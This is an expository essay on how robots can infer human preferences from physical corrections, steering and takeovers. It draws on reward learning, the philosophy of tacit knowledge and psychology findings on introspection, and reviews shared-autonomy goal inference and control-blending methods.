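# Physical corrections as a way of conveying preferences that are hard to put into words

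## What a physical correction is and what has to be inferred from it

A physical correction is a push, nudge or steering input that a person makes to change what a machine is doing while it is doing it. People correct robot arms that work beside them and machines that they ride in or operate from a distance. Roboticists study the cases that involve touch under the name physical human–robot interaction. Much of that field concerns how to detect contact quickly and keep it from hurting anyone. More recent research uses the contact as evidence of what the person wants.

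*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table where someone is sitting. The arm does the job but carries the mug higher above the table than the person would like. The person presses the arm down by hand. The arm gives way, the mug travels lower for a moment, and the person lets go. This leaves open what the arm should do for the rest of the trip.

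### The push as a disturbance

Control engineering has three standard answers. The arm can resist, so that its motors work against the hand and hold the mug on the planned path. It can go limp on contact and let the person move it freely. Or it can yield like a spring, which is the idea of impedance control, the most common method for robots that touch people. In its simplest form, impedance control computes the motor effort $u_r$ from two gaps:

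$$u_r = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot q_r - \dot q)$$

Here $q$ is the arm's actual position, $q_r$ is its planned position at that moment, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding velocities. The stiffness $K$ acts like a spring and the damping $B$ like a shock absorber. The higher $K$ is, the less a light press moves the arm. The person feels the arm pull back toward the plan, and when they let go, it lifts the mug back to its old height.

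Losey and colleagues point out that with all three answers, the arm returns to its earlier path once the person lets go.

*Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) compared a fuller set of reactions on a lightweight seven-joint arm. The arm could carry on, stop, float while its motors cancelled only gravity, float with its apparent inertia scaled down, or move away from the contact. The paper added a scheme for lighter contact, in which a push against the direction of travel slows the arm, then stops it, and with more force slides it backwards along its path. A person can slow the mug or send it back but can't make it travel lower, because the arm stays on its planned path and carries on once the person steps aside. Above a set force, the controller treats the contact as an accident and switches to one of the other reactions. It therefore separates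 wanted from unwanted contact by how hard it is, but neither kind changes the plan.

Nine years later, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, divided the handling of contact into seven phases, from anticipating a collision to deciding what to do afterwards. Their detection method, taken from fault diagnosis, models a collision as if it were a fault in one of the robot's own motors. A later phase sorts contacts into accidental and intentional. The coffee question falls in the final phase, where the robot has to decide how to proceed. The paper notes that an intentional touch might mean the person wants to start working with the robot, and calls this decision "still a relatively open problem".

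Some recent controllers are still designed to yield to a push and then return to the planned motion. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) attaches a virtual spring and damper to a humanoid's shoulders, elbows and hands, which pulls each of them towards its target motion. *CompliantBot* (2026) aims to allow temporary deviations during contact and resume the task once the force has gone. *ADAPT* (2026) leans towards resistance. Its walking humanoid estimates outside forces and adjusts its whole posture to counteract them, in simulated tests with pulls on the torso of up to 60 newtons. These responses are sensible when somebody bumps into a robot in a corridor. But a deliberate press can produce much the same forces at the joints as a bump, and a controller with a fixed plan cannot use the difference between them.

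Losey and colleagues define "disturbance" precisely. A robot's plan is the best path by some standard, and a controller that treats a push as a disturbance returns to the plan without changing that standard. In terms of probability, this amounts to assuming that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. On that assumption, the press on the arm carries no information about height, since a person who liked high mugs would have been just as likely to press down. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues had already rejected the assumption and argued that a push is useful information about how the robot should do its task. Their argument depends on the push being deliberate, and Losey and colleagues claim only that pushes often are.

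### What the person does and what the machine observes

Pushing a machine is one of several ways to tell it what one wants, and the others leave different records. The main unit in these records is the trajectory, which is the whole path of a motion through time, including position, orientation and speed. The mug's trajectory includes where it is, how far it tilts and how fast it moves at every instant between cabinet and table.

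| Form | What the person does | What the machine observes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | Pushes, nudges or steers during the motion | A force or displacement, and the motion that it altered |
| Intervention | Steps in by any means, from a brief correction to a full takeover | What the machine was doing, when the person stepped in, and what the person did next |
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task as an example, often by guiding a passive arm | One complete trajectory |
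| Pairwise comparison | Watches two performances and picks the better | Two trajectories and a choice |
| Spoken instruction | Says what they want | Words |

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a factory worker teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The worker first guides the arm through the whole task. When the arm then tries alone and brings the leg in at the wrong angle, the worker takes hold of the arm and corrects only that part of the motion. Later, the worker watches several attempts and ranks them. The robot stores the demonstration as one full-length trajectory. For the correction, it stores both its own motion and the snippet the worker replaced it with.

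A correction is a relative judgement. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define it as a change that, when added to a stretch of the machine's behaviour, gives something better than that stretch. A demonstration doesn't refer to an earlier attempt, and they generally assume that it is optimal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the corrected motion is more acceptable than what the robot was about to do, but may still fall short of what the person would ideally like. For example, someone who pushes the mug down to twenty centimetres may have wanted ten but got tired of pushing.

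Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these forms of feedback as choices and interpret each according to the options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, there are two options. In a demonstration, the options are implicitly all possible trajectories, and in a physical correction they are all the displacements the person's hand could have produced. The paper illustrates this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal square. A demonstration that goes round the rug to the goal is evidence that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug and also to reach the goal, because many other paths would have missed the goal. A correction that shifts the path off the rug is evidence only that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, since every corrected path under consideration still ends at the goal. The robot can therefore infer less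 from the correction, even if the two final paths are identical.

The scheme also needs a grounding, which links each signal to the motions it refers to. Demonstrations and comparisons need almost none, because the person produces or picks a trajectory directly. Words need one because a robot can score a path but cannot score the sentence "Do not go over the water" until something translates it into paths. The need is less obvious for a press, but the hand displaces the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to guess what the person would have wanted for the rest of the motion. A common approach is to bend the planned trajectory smoothly through the new point while keeping its two ends fixed.

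One instruction can apply to more situations than one push. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to align a robot with preferences such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee. That preference covers all electronics and applies whenever the robot is carrying coffee, whereas a push on the robot's arm moves it away from one laptop on one occasion.

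Steering differs from an occasional push because it can go on throughout the task. In shared control, which many papers call shared autonomy, the person's input and the machine's own planning jointly determine the motion. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula for mixing the two:

$$u_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

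With $\alpha = 0$ the person has full control, and with $\alpha = 1$ the machine does. If the person steers the mug downwards at ten centimetres a second, the machine's plan is to keep the mug at the same height, and $\alpha$ is one half, the mug sinks at five centimetres a second. Mixing of this kind does not by itself teach the machine anything. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises shared control between a robot and a person touching it because the person can change the robot's motion temporarily but not its long-term behaviour.

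### Where to go, how to go, or only what to do next

A machine that learns from the press still has to infer what the person wants to change. It may be the destination, if the person is pushing the mug toward a lower shelf because they want it there. In much research on shared autonomy, the machine infers from a person's inputs which of several objects or places they are heading for, and it assumes that the goal is the only thing it does not know.

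In the coffee scene, the arm is moving to the right place in the wrong manner. Manner is how a task is done, including its force, speed, distance and angle. To learn manner, a robot needs a way to represent what the person cares about during the task. Most work on corrections uses a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants.

A robot can also copy a person's correction without inferring what the person wants. In *PAKT* (2026), a person who sees a robot going wrong holds down a button that pauses the robot's policy (the learned controller that turns what the robot senses into its next action). The person then moves the arm by hand or with an input device, and the system logs the observations, actions and rewards as further training data. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) retains more of the context by pairing the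 motion the policy predicted but never carried out with the person's corrective motion from the same starting state. It then trains the policy to prefer the correction. Singh (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, uses corrections to guide a small add-on controller rather than as movements to imitate. The states just before people step in determine when the controller should become active, the direction of their corrections narrows where it should search, and success at the task determines the movement it finally makes.

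These interpretations of the press lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. If the arm must pass over a second table on its way, a robot that inferred only a destination has no reason to move lower there. A robot that copied the action may move lower, depending on how its policy generalises from the circumstances it recorded. A robot that inferred a reward function that favours staying close to tables will move lower over the second table too, and Losey and colleagues give this as their reason for learning a reward function. But if the reward function is wrong, the robot will repeat the mistake at the second table.

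### A formula for what someone wants

The reward functions in this research are mostly simple sums. Each term has a feature, which is a measurable aspect of behaviour such as the mug's height above the table, and a weight, which is the number saying how much that feature counts and in which direction. For a trajectory $\xi$ with total feature values $\Phi(\xi)$ and weights $\theta$, the score is

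$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

One person might put a weight of −1 on a path's average height, in tens of centimetres, and −3 on its average tilt, in tens of degrees. A high, level path at 40 centimetres then scores −4. A low path at 10 centimetres with 5 degrees of tilt scores −1 − 1.5, or −2.5, so this person prefers the low path. Somebody who worries more about spills might put a weight of −10 on tilt. The low path then scores −6, so this person prefers the high one. Both people use the same features and differ only in their weights. In the usual set-up, an engineer gives the robot the list of features in advance and the robot has to find the weights.

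To get from a push to the weights, the robot also needs a model of how people choose. Nobody pushes perfectly, so most of the work assumes a noisily rational person, who is likelier to choose an action the better it serves their aims but sometimes errs. The name Boltzmann model refers to the same assumption, which Jeon and colleagues write in the form

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

where $\beta$ says how reliable the person is. Give the first coffee drinker a straight choice between the two paths. With $\beta = 1$ the model predicts the low path about 82 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ about 99 per cent. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, which brings back the older view of the push as a disturbance. The robot then runs the model in reverse and asks which weights would have made the press it felt a likely thing for a person to do. Losey and colleagues turned this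 into a learning rule fast enough to work during the task, and tested it with people.

Inferring the preference behind a correction rarely gives a single answer. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction perfectly and still infer the wrong preference. Likewise, the press on the coffee arm lowered the mug, but it may also have tilted it, slowed it down and brought it nearer to the person in the chair.

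How much of what people want can a machine infer from their pushes, steering and takeovers, and when does it infer the wrong thing? If people can give a machine only words, does it miss any information that a physical correction would have provided?

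## In what senses a preference can resist being put into words

A client who says "I can't put it into words" about how hard they like a massage could mean any of four things:

1. Inexpressible: no sentence, however long or technical, would fix the preference for any listener.
2. Inarticulate: the person recognises the right behaviour when they meet it but can't describe it.
3. Costly: the words exist, but finding and saying them takes too much effort, or the everyday ones are too coarse.
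4. Unsettled: the person has no definite preference until they meet the behaviour, so they have nothing to describe yet.

These cases look alike to an observer, because in each one the person stops talking and reaches for the machine, but they call for different remedies. An inarticulate client might need only a measuring instrument, while one whose preference is unsettled needs to try a few massages. If the preference is inexpressible, neither a larger vocabulary nor more patience will help.

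### "Press with 4.2 newtons"

The obvious objection to calling a preference about massage inexpressible is that "press with 4.2 newtons" is a perfectly good sentence. A newton is a unit of force, and 4.2 of them is roughly the weight of 430 grams. A robot with a good force sensor can follow the instruction directly. The sentence does need additions, because what the skin feels depends on pressure, which is force divided by area:

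$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

A force of 4.2 newtons produces a pressure of 14 kilopascals through a thumb tip of 3 square centimetres, but only 0.7 kilopascals through a palm of 60 square centimetres. The instruction therefore has to specify the contact area, as well as where to press, at what angle, and how the force should rise and fall. These details add more numbers, but the instruction can still be put into words.

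Research on corrections strengthens the objection. A robot that learns a reward function from a push stores it as a list of weights, which anyone can print. A formula therefore expresses whatever the robot has learned about the person. If the preference is inexpressible, the robot didn't fully learn it from the push.

A massage client can't say how many newtons of force they prefer, because they feel only that the thumb is too light and then that it is about right. Somebody else could express the preference, though. An experimenter could put a sensor under the thumb, wait for the client to say "stop", and read off the force. The usual reply, that the client has no access to the number, is therefore true but shows only that the client can't express the preference, not that nobody can.

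People can say a good deal during a massage that they could not have said before it. Suppose the client can tell sixteen levels of pressure apart but has only four words for them: light, medium, firm and hard. If each word covers four levels, a word spoken beforehand leaves the robot with four levels to choose from. Once the robot is pressing, the client can answer each attempt with "harder" or "softer", and four such answers single out one level, since $2^4 = 16$. Timing therefore complicates any comparison between words and touch, because a push comes during the motion and an instruction usually comes before it. An experiment that finds pushes more informative may have measured the effect of timing.

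The gap between a car and a cyclist can be given in metres, as traffic rules in several countries do when they set a minimum, so a passenger can easily say "leave a metre and a half". But the right gap may depend on the car's speed, the width of the road, the wind, the oncoming traffic and how steadily the cyclist is riding. With only four levels of each, a complete table has $4^5$, or 1,024, entries. Nobody would dictate that before a drive, so the preference is at least laborious to state. The passenger may also be unable to put most of the entries into words, and may know that a gap is too small only when the car is that close to the cyclist.

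There is no everyday unit for how tightly a shirt is folded, though one could give the finished size, say 30 by 20 centimetres and 3 centimetres thick. Someone who has always stuffed shirts into a drawer may have no preference about this until a robot lays two folded shirts in front of them. Once they have a preference, they can say "like the one on the left", which is enough for a listener who can see the shirts.

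### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosophical literature on things people know but cannot say is mostly about skills and recognition, and less about preferences. Its best-known figure, Michael Polanyi, used the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). Someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to explain how they keep their balance.

Physics can tell part of it. In a steady turn at speed $v$, a rider who leans at an angle $\varphi$ stays up by following a curve of radius

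$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\varphi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. The formula holds for cyclists who have never heard of it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. So this part of the cyclist's knowledge is expressible, and the cyclist is inarticulate about it. The formula resembles the sentence about 4.2 newtons, which is also accurate and also unavailable to the person it describes.

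Polanyi explained the inability by where people direct their attention. They can say what they are attending to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to it. A cyclist, for example, watches the road and relies on small shifts of weight. Polanyi added that focusing wholly on one of these particulars destroys its meaning. If he is right about skills, something similar could happen during a massage. The client attends to a sore shoulder easing and relies on the force and angle of the therapist's thumb. To describe the massage, they have to turn their attention to the thumb, and may then lose track of whether the shoulder feels better.

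In a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a philosophical blog post, points out that Polanyi admitted the difficulty of saying exactly what this means. The post suggests defining the tacit negatively, as whatever one can't tell, with the exact claim depending on what counts as telling. Polanyi's own example of recognising a face shows that people can be inarticulate about what they know, since they can pick out a friend in a crowd but usually can't say how. It isn't an example of something inexpressible, though, because a photograph captures much of what the description leaves out, and a computer stores the photograph as numbers.

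### Whether knowing how is knowing a truth

A separate debate is about whether a skill consists of facts at all. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing how, such as knowing how to swim, from knowing that, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy. He attacked the "intellectualist legend" that knowing how comes down to knowing facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of Ryle's main argument, which is a regress. Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing some fact, and that people must consider a fact before they can use it. Considering a fact is also something people do, so they must know how to do it. That would require considering another fact first, and so on without end, and nobody could ever act.

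The philosopher Carl Ginet replied that people use facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know this opens the door, but they don't say so, even silently. Similarly, a passenger who jerks the wheel away from a cyclist may be acting on a definite belief about distance that they have never put into words.

Ryle also adapted a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A student understands an argument's premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts the rule as another premise but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and further rules don't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule means being able to perform an operation, an ability that extra information doesn't supply. Some philosophers reply that such a student hasn't really understood the premises.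 On either view, a sentence conveys something only to a listener who can already do something with it. "Press with 4.2 newtons" means little to a masseur who has no sense of how much force a newton is. Since every sentence fails with some listener, the claim that a preference is inexpressible is interesting only if it applies even to capable listeners.

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived the view that Ryle had attacked, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, a person knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that they know is a way for them to swim.

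The view that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about how to do it faces a counterexample. A swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and says to a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, so they now know a truth about how to swim, but they still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner has the right truth but has not grasped it in a practical way (in their terms, "under a practical mode of presentation").

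Critics have found the practical way of grasping obscure, and some suspect that it is just knowing how. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that it can't adequately solve the problem. Stanley later tried to do without it, by saying that the beginner learns only how they could swim after training, but needs a way to swim in their present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case from Glick in reply. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims and then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. Her body hasn't changed, so she learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the water.

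The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has offered a more concrete account, in which a practical grasp resembles a computer program that breaks a task down into steps the person or system can already carry out. In the massage example, "press with 4.2 newtons" may be a single executable step for a robot with force control. The client can't produce that sentence, and a human masseur couldn't carry it out without practice.

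In their reply, Stanley and Williamson concede a good deal to people who think some things have to be shown. The truth the beginner learns contains the word "that", which picks out a way of swimming only because there is a swimmer to point at. Even with the swimmer in view, the beginner lacks the practical grasp, which presumably comes from getting into the water. So a philosopher can hold that all knowing how is knowledge of truths and still accept that neither telling nor showing is enough to teach a skill.

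But preferences differ from skills. The massage client doesn't need to know how to give a massage, since the robot can already press. The client only has to indicate which of the robot's possible massages they want. Saying "like that" at the right moment may be enough, even though it wouldn't teach anyone to swim. The debate about skills therefore gives a reason to think that people can act on what they can't describe, but no reason to think that their preferences can't be described.

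### What happens when people give reasons

People who are asked to describe a preference they struggle to put into words might describe something else and then come to believe that description, which would be worse than giving no answer. Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this in two experiments in *Thinking too much*.

In the first, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had also judged. Before rating them, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for the students who had written about their major and 0.11, close to no relationship, for those who had analysed the jams.

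In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and ratings from students who had already taken the courses served as expert opinion. Some participants wrote down their reasons, and others rated how much each piece of information affected them. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did, though AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Thinking Too Much*, reports a weaker effect for writing reasons than for rating everything. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

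The MIT Press Reader raises doubts about the jam experiment. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, so their answers were consistent with each other and differed only from the experts'.

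That is a weakness if the subject is preference, because a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) made the same criticism of the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and judged choices by the participants' own later satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. They asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to rate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then picked one to take home while no one was watching.

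Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 out of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 out of 22 of those who had. About 25 days later, the experimenters reached 40 of the women by telephone and asked, among other things, whether the poster was on the wall and how much money it would take to buy it back. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues think that the features people can easily put into words temporarily changed their judgement, and that their original taste then returned. The study is small, but it comes closer than the jam study to showing that people can misdescribe their preferences by their own standards.

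A related finding is that describing a face in words can make people worse at recognising it, though the effect is smaller than it first seemed and depends on timing. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were about 25 percentage points worse at picking the robber out of a line-up. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found a drop of 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video and 16 points when they wrote it twenty minutes later.

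There is less support for the bolder idea that people choose better when they are distracted from thinking at all. In one early study, 60 per cent of distracted participants picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought it over. According to The MIT Press Reader, many laboratories failed to reproduce this result, and in an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whatever they did beforehand.

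The strongest evidence that people can describe their preferences comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than outside observers who had seen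 every choice.

These weights play the same role as those in a robot's reward function. If the features have names that people understand, the robot may be able to ask how much each one matters and get a useful answer. But Morris and colleagues gave their participants the list of attributes. The jam tasters had to come up with their own, and so does a massage client trying to say what is wrong. The two results are compatible if people are fairly good at weighing features that have been named for them but poor at naming them.

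### Preferences that form during the choice

All of this assumes that the person already has a preference to report. Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people often form one when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result. In the classic experiments, many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, but then set a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

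In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported another example. He offered people a plain option and an "enriched" one, which had more good features and more bad ones. People asked to choose an option favoured the enriched one more than people asked to reject an option did, as if choosing drew their attention to good features and rejecting drew it to bad ones. But *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,026 people and found no consistent effect. Two of the eight scenarios matched Shafir's result, two showed the opposite, and four showed no effect. Preferences may still depend on how one asks for them, but this pattern is a poor basis for assuming that a person who pushes a robot's arm, and so rejects what it was about to do, is mostly revealing what they dislike.

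People can also lose track of a preference they have just expressed. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and pick a favourite. The experimenters then secretly turned the jars over, gave shoppers a second sample that came from the option they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. The Psychologist reports that they were as confident about their choice on swapped trials as on ordinary ones, though they noticed more often when the two products were very different.

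This casts some doubt on the idea that people know the right behaviour when they meet it. Some of the shoppers may have had no real preference between similar jams, while others may have had one and failed to recognise it a moment later. The poster study points the other way, since a taste that returns after three weeks was probably there all along. How settled a preference is seems to depend on the person and on what they are judging. A massage client, for example, could have a definite preference about pressure and none about rhythm.

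### What experiments on robots could test

No experiment could show that a preference is inexpressible. Even if a hundred descriptions fail, the next might succeed. And if a robot learns the preference from being pushed, its stored weights already amount to a description.

The easiest things to test are whether a preference takes a lot of time and effort to describe and whether words are too coarse to describe it precisely. An experimenter can have people convey the same preference by talking and by pushing, and measure the time, effort and remaining error. If the only difficulty with words is the time and effort they take, the error should shrink as people take longer and say more.

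To find out whether people can't put a preference into words, the experimenter needs to know that they have a stable one. A client might feel a series of pressures several times, in random order, and pick nearly the same one each time. If their careful description still leads a capable listener to the wrong pressure, they can recognise what they can't describe. The experimenter could then offer them vocabulary, such as a numbered scale they have practised with. If the error disappears, they lacked a name for the feature.

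If a preference is unsettled, the pressure a person ends at should depend on where they started. The robot could begin one massage at 2 newtons and another at 8, and let the client adjust each by hand. Someone with a settled preference for about 4.2 newtons should end near it both times. If they stop at 3 when they start low and at 6 when they start high, their preference may have formed around whatever they felt first. Or they may have stopped pushing once the pressure was tolerable, because pushing takes effort. Letting them use a dial that takes no effort to turn, or having them compare 3 and 6 newtons directly, would help distinguish these explanations.

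All these tests need participants who bring their own preferences. If an experimenter tells people to teach the robot to keep the cup low, the experimenter has already put the preference into words. The study can still measure whether pushing is quicker or more exact than talking, but it cannot show whether people have preferences they can't describe.

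## Inferring the goal of someone who is steering

A person's destination is easier for a machine to infer than their taste in pressure or distance, because there are usually only a few possible destinations. Suppose someone with little use of their hands is using a joystick to move an assistive robot arm toward one of two cups on a table, one to the left and one to the right. The arm can move its gripper in three directions and turn it about three axes, but the joystick has only two axes. The person therefore has to keep switching between control modes, such as one for moving across the table and another for moving up and down. In an experiment in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), the joystick needed five modes, and a headrest with three switches, for people who can't use a joystick, needed seven.

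Shared control can take over much of this work if the arm can infer which cup the person wants. In the standard setup, the arm has a list of the objects on the table and their positions, and it infers the goal only from the joystick input.

### From joystick inputs to a probability

Most systems use Bayes' rule, which says how much to change a belief when new evidence arrives. For two cups, it is easiest to write in terms of odds:

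$$\frac{P(\text{left}\mid u_1,\dots,u_n)}{P(\text{right}\mid u_1,\dots,u_n)} = \frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(u_1\mid \text{left})}{P(u_1\mid \text{right})}\times\dots\times\frac{P(u_n\mid \text{left})}{P(u_n\mid \text{right})}$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the joystick inputs so far. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are 1 if both cups are equally likely at the start. Each later fraction is the probability of an input if the person wants the left cup, divided by its probability if they want the other cup. Suppose this ratio is 2 for a leftward input. Starting from even odds, one such input makes the odds 2 to 1, two make them 4 to 1 and three make them 8 to 1. The probability that the person wants the left cup rises from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89. A forward input is equally likely for either cup, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

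The factor of two has to come from a model of how people steer. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the noisily rational model to each input, scoring it by its cost to someone with a given goal. Suppose the gripper is midway between the cups, and the cost of a leftward input is 0.69 higher for someone who wants the right cup than for someone who wants the left. The input is then $e^{0.69}$, or about 2, times as likely to come from someone who wants the left cup.

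They also warn against inferring the goal from where the gripper has gone, because once the arm is helping, it causes some of that motion itself. If the arm moved left on a weak guess, that movement would count as evidence for the left cup and steadily strengthen the guess. Their system therefore uses only the person's inputs.

### Guessing one goal and blending

In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described a general scheme called policy blending. The arm predicts the most likely goal, computes the command it would use to get there by itself, and combines that command with the person's in a weighted sum, where $\alpha$ is the arm's share of control. Designs differ mainly in how they set $\alpha$, which usually rises with confidence in the predicted goal.

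In Gopinath and Argall's rule, the arm gives no help until the probability of the likeliest of $n$ goals passes $1.2/n$. Its share of control then rises linearly to a maximum of 0.7, reached when the probability is $1.4/n$. With two cups, these thresholds are 0.6 and 0.7. The first leftward input raises the probability to 0.67 and the arm's share to about 0.47, and the second raises the share to its maximum. If the person now pushes fully right while the arm's own command is full speed left, the gripper still moves left at 40 per cent of full speed, because $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

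Other designs divide control differently. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's share at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's commands with the robot's when the person steps in to correct a robot that is still learning a task. It gives the person more control if their command differs from the robot's, if the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or if they push the controls hard.

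One known weakness of blending is that a mixture of two good commands can be a bad one, because nothing checks the resulting motion. If a vase stands in front of the gripper, and the person steers left around it while the arm plans to pass on the right, averaging the two commands sends the gripper straight into the vase. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows mathematically that blending a safe human input with a safe machine input can produce an unsafe one.

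The arm also has to wait until it is fairly sure of the goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) measured this delay with an arm that helps people pick up bites of food from a plate. A system that predicted the goal before helping took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

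### Helping before the goal is clear

The 2015 system avoids the wait by looking for actions that are useful whichever goal is right. Both cups are in front of the gripper, so the arm can start moving forward before the person has shown a preference. In the feeding task, the arm can tilt the fork and bring it close to all the bites.

The arm scores each possible action $a$ by its average cost over the goals:

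$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ from Bayes' rule, $x$ is the arm's position and $u$ is the person's input. $Q_g$ is the total cost from now on if the arm takes action $a$ and the goal is $g$. The arm chooses the action with the lowest average cost. An exact solution would also have to plan for everything the arm might learn later, which takes far too much computation. Javdani and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the arm will learn the goal at the next step, a method known as hindsight optimization. An arm that works this way never moves just to find out what the person wants. The researchers see this as an advantage because they expect people would find such movements frustrating.

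In a simple version of this design, the arm heads for the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the cups are 10 centimetres to either side of the centre line, the arm first heads for the point midway between them. After three leftward inputs, it aims 7.8 centimetres to the left of that point.

The 2015 paper compares this method with blending in a study of ten people, nine men and one woman, all with experience in robotics. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once per system, and half began with blending. Both systems used the same goal prediction, but blending helped only when the gripper was near an object. People finished faster (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimization.

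Participants were divided on which system they preferred. On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, their average preference was 2.9, which leans towards blending, the slower system. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 on average and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people prefer blending, but it also provides no evidence that the gain in speed made them prefer hindsight optimization. They knew they were faster with hindsight optimization, yet felt more in control with blending. One said they still disliked the feeling that the system had a mind of its own.

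The recordings suggest why preferences were split. Some of the people who preferred hindsight optimization had learned to let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One never pushed the joystick forward in any of three trials. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, which suggests it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen. In the 2017 experiments, people again showed no clear preference when grasping objects, but they preferred hindsight optimization for the harder feeding task. People may be more willing to give up control when a task is tedious to do by hand.

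### Learning to help without a list of goals

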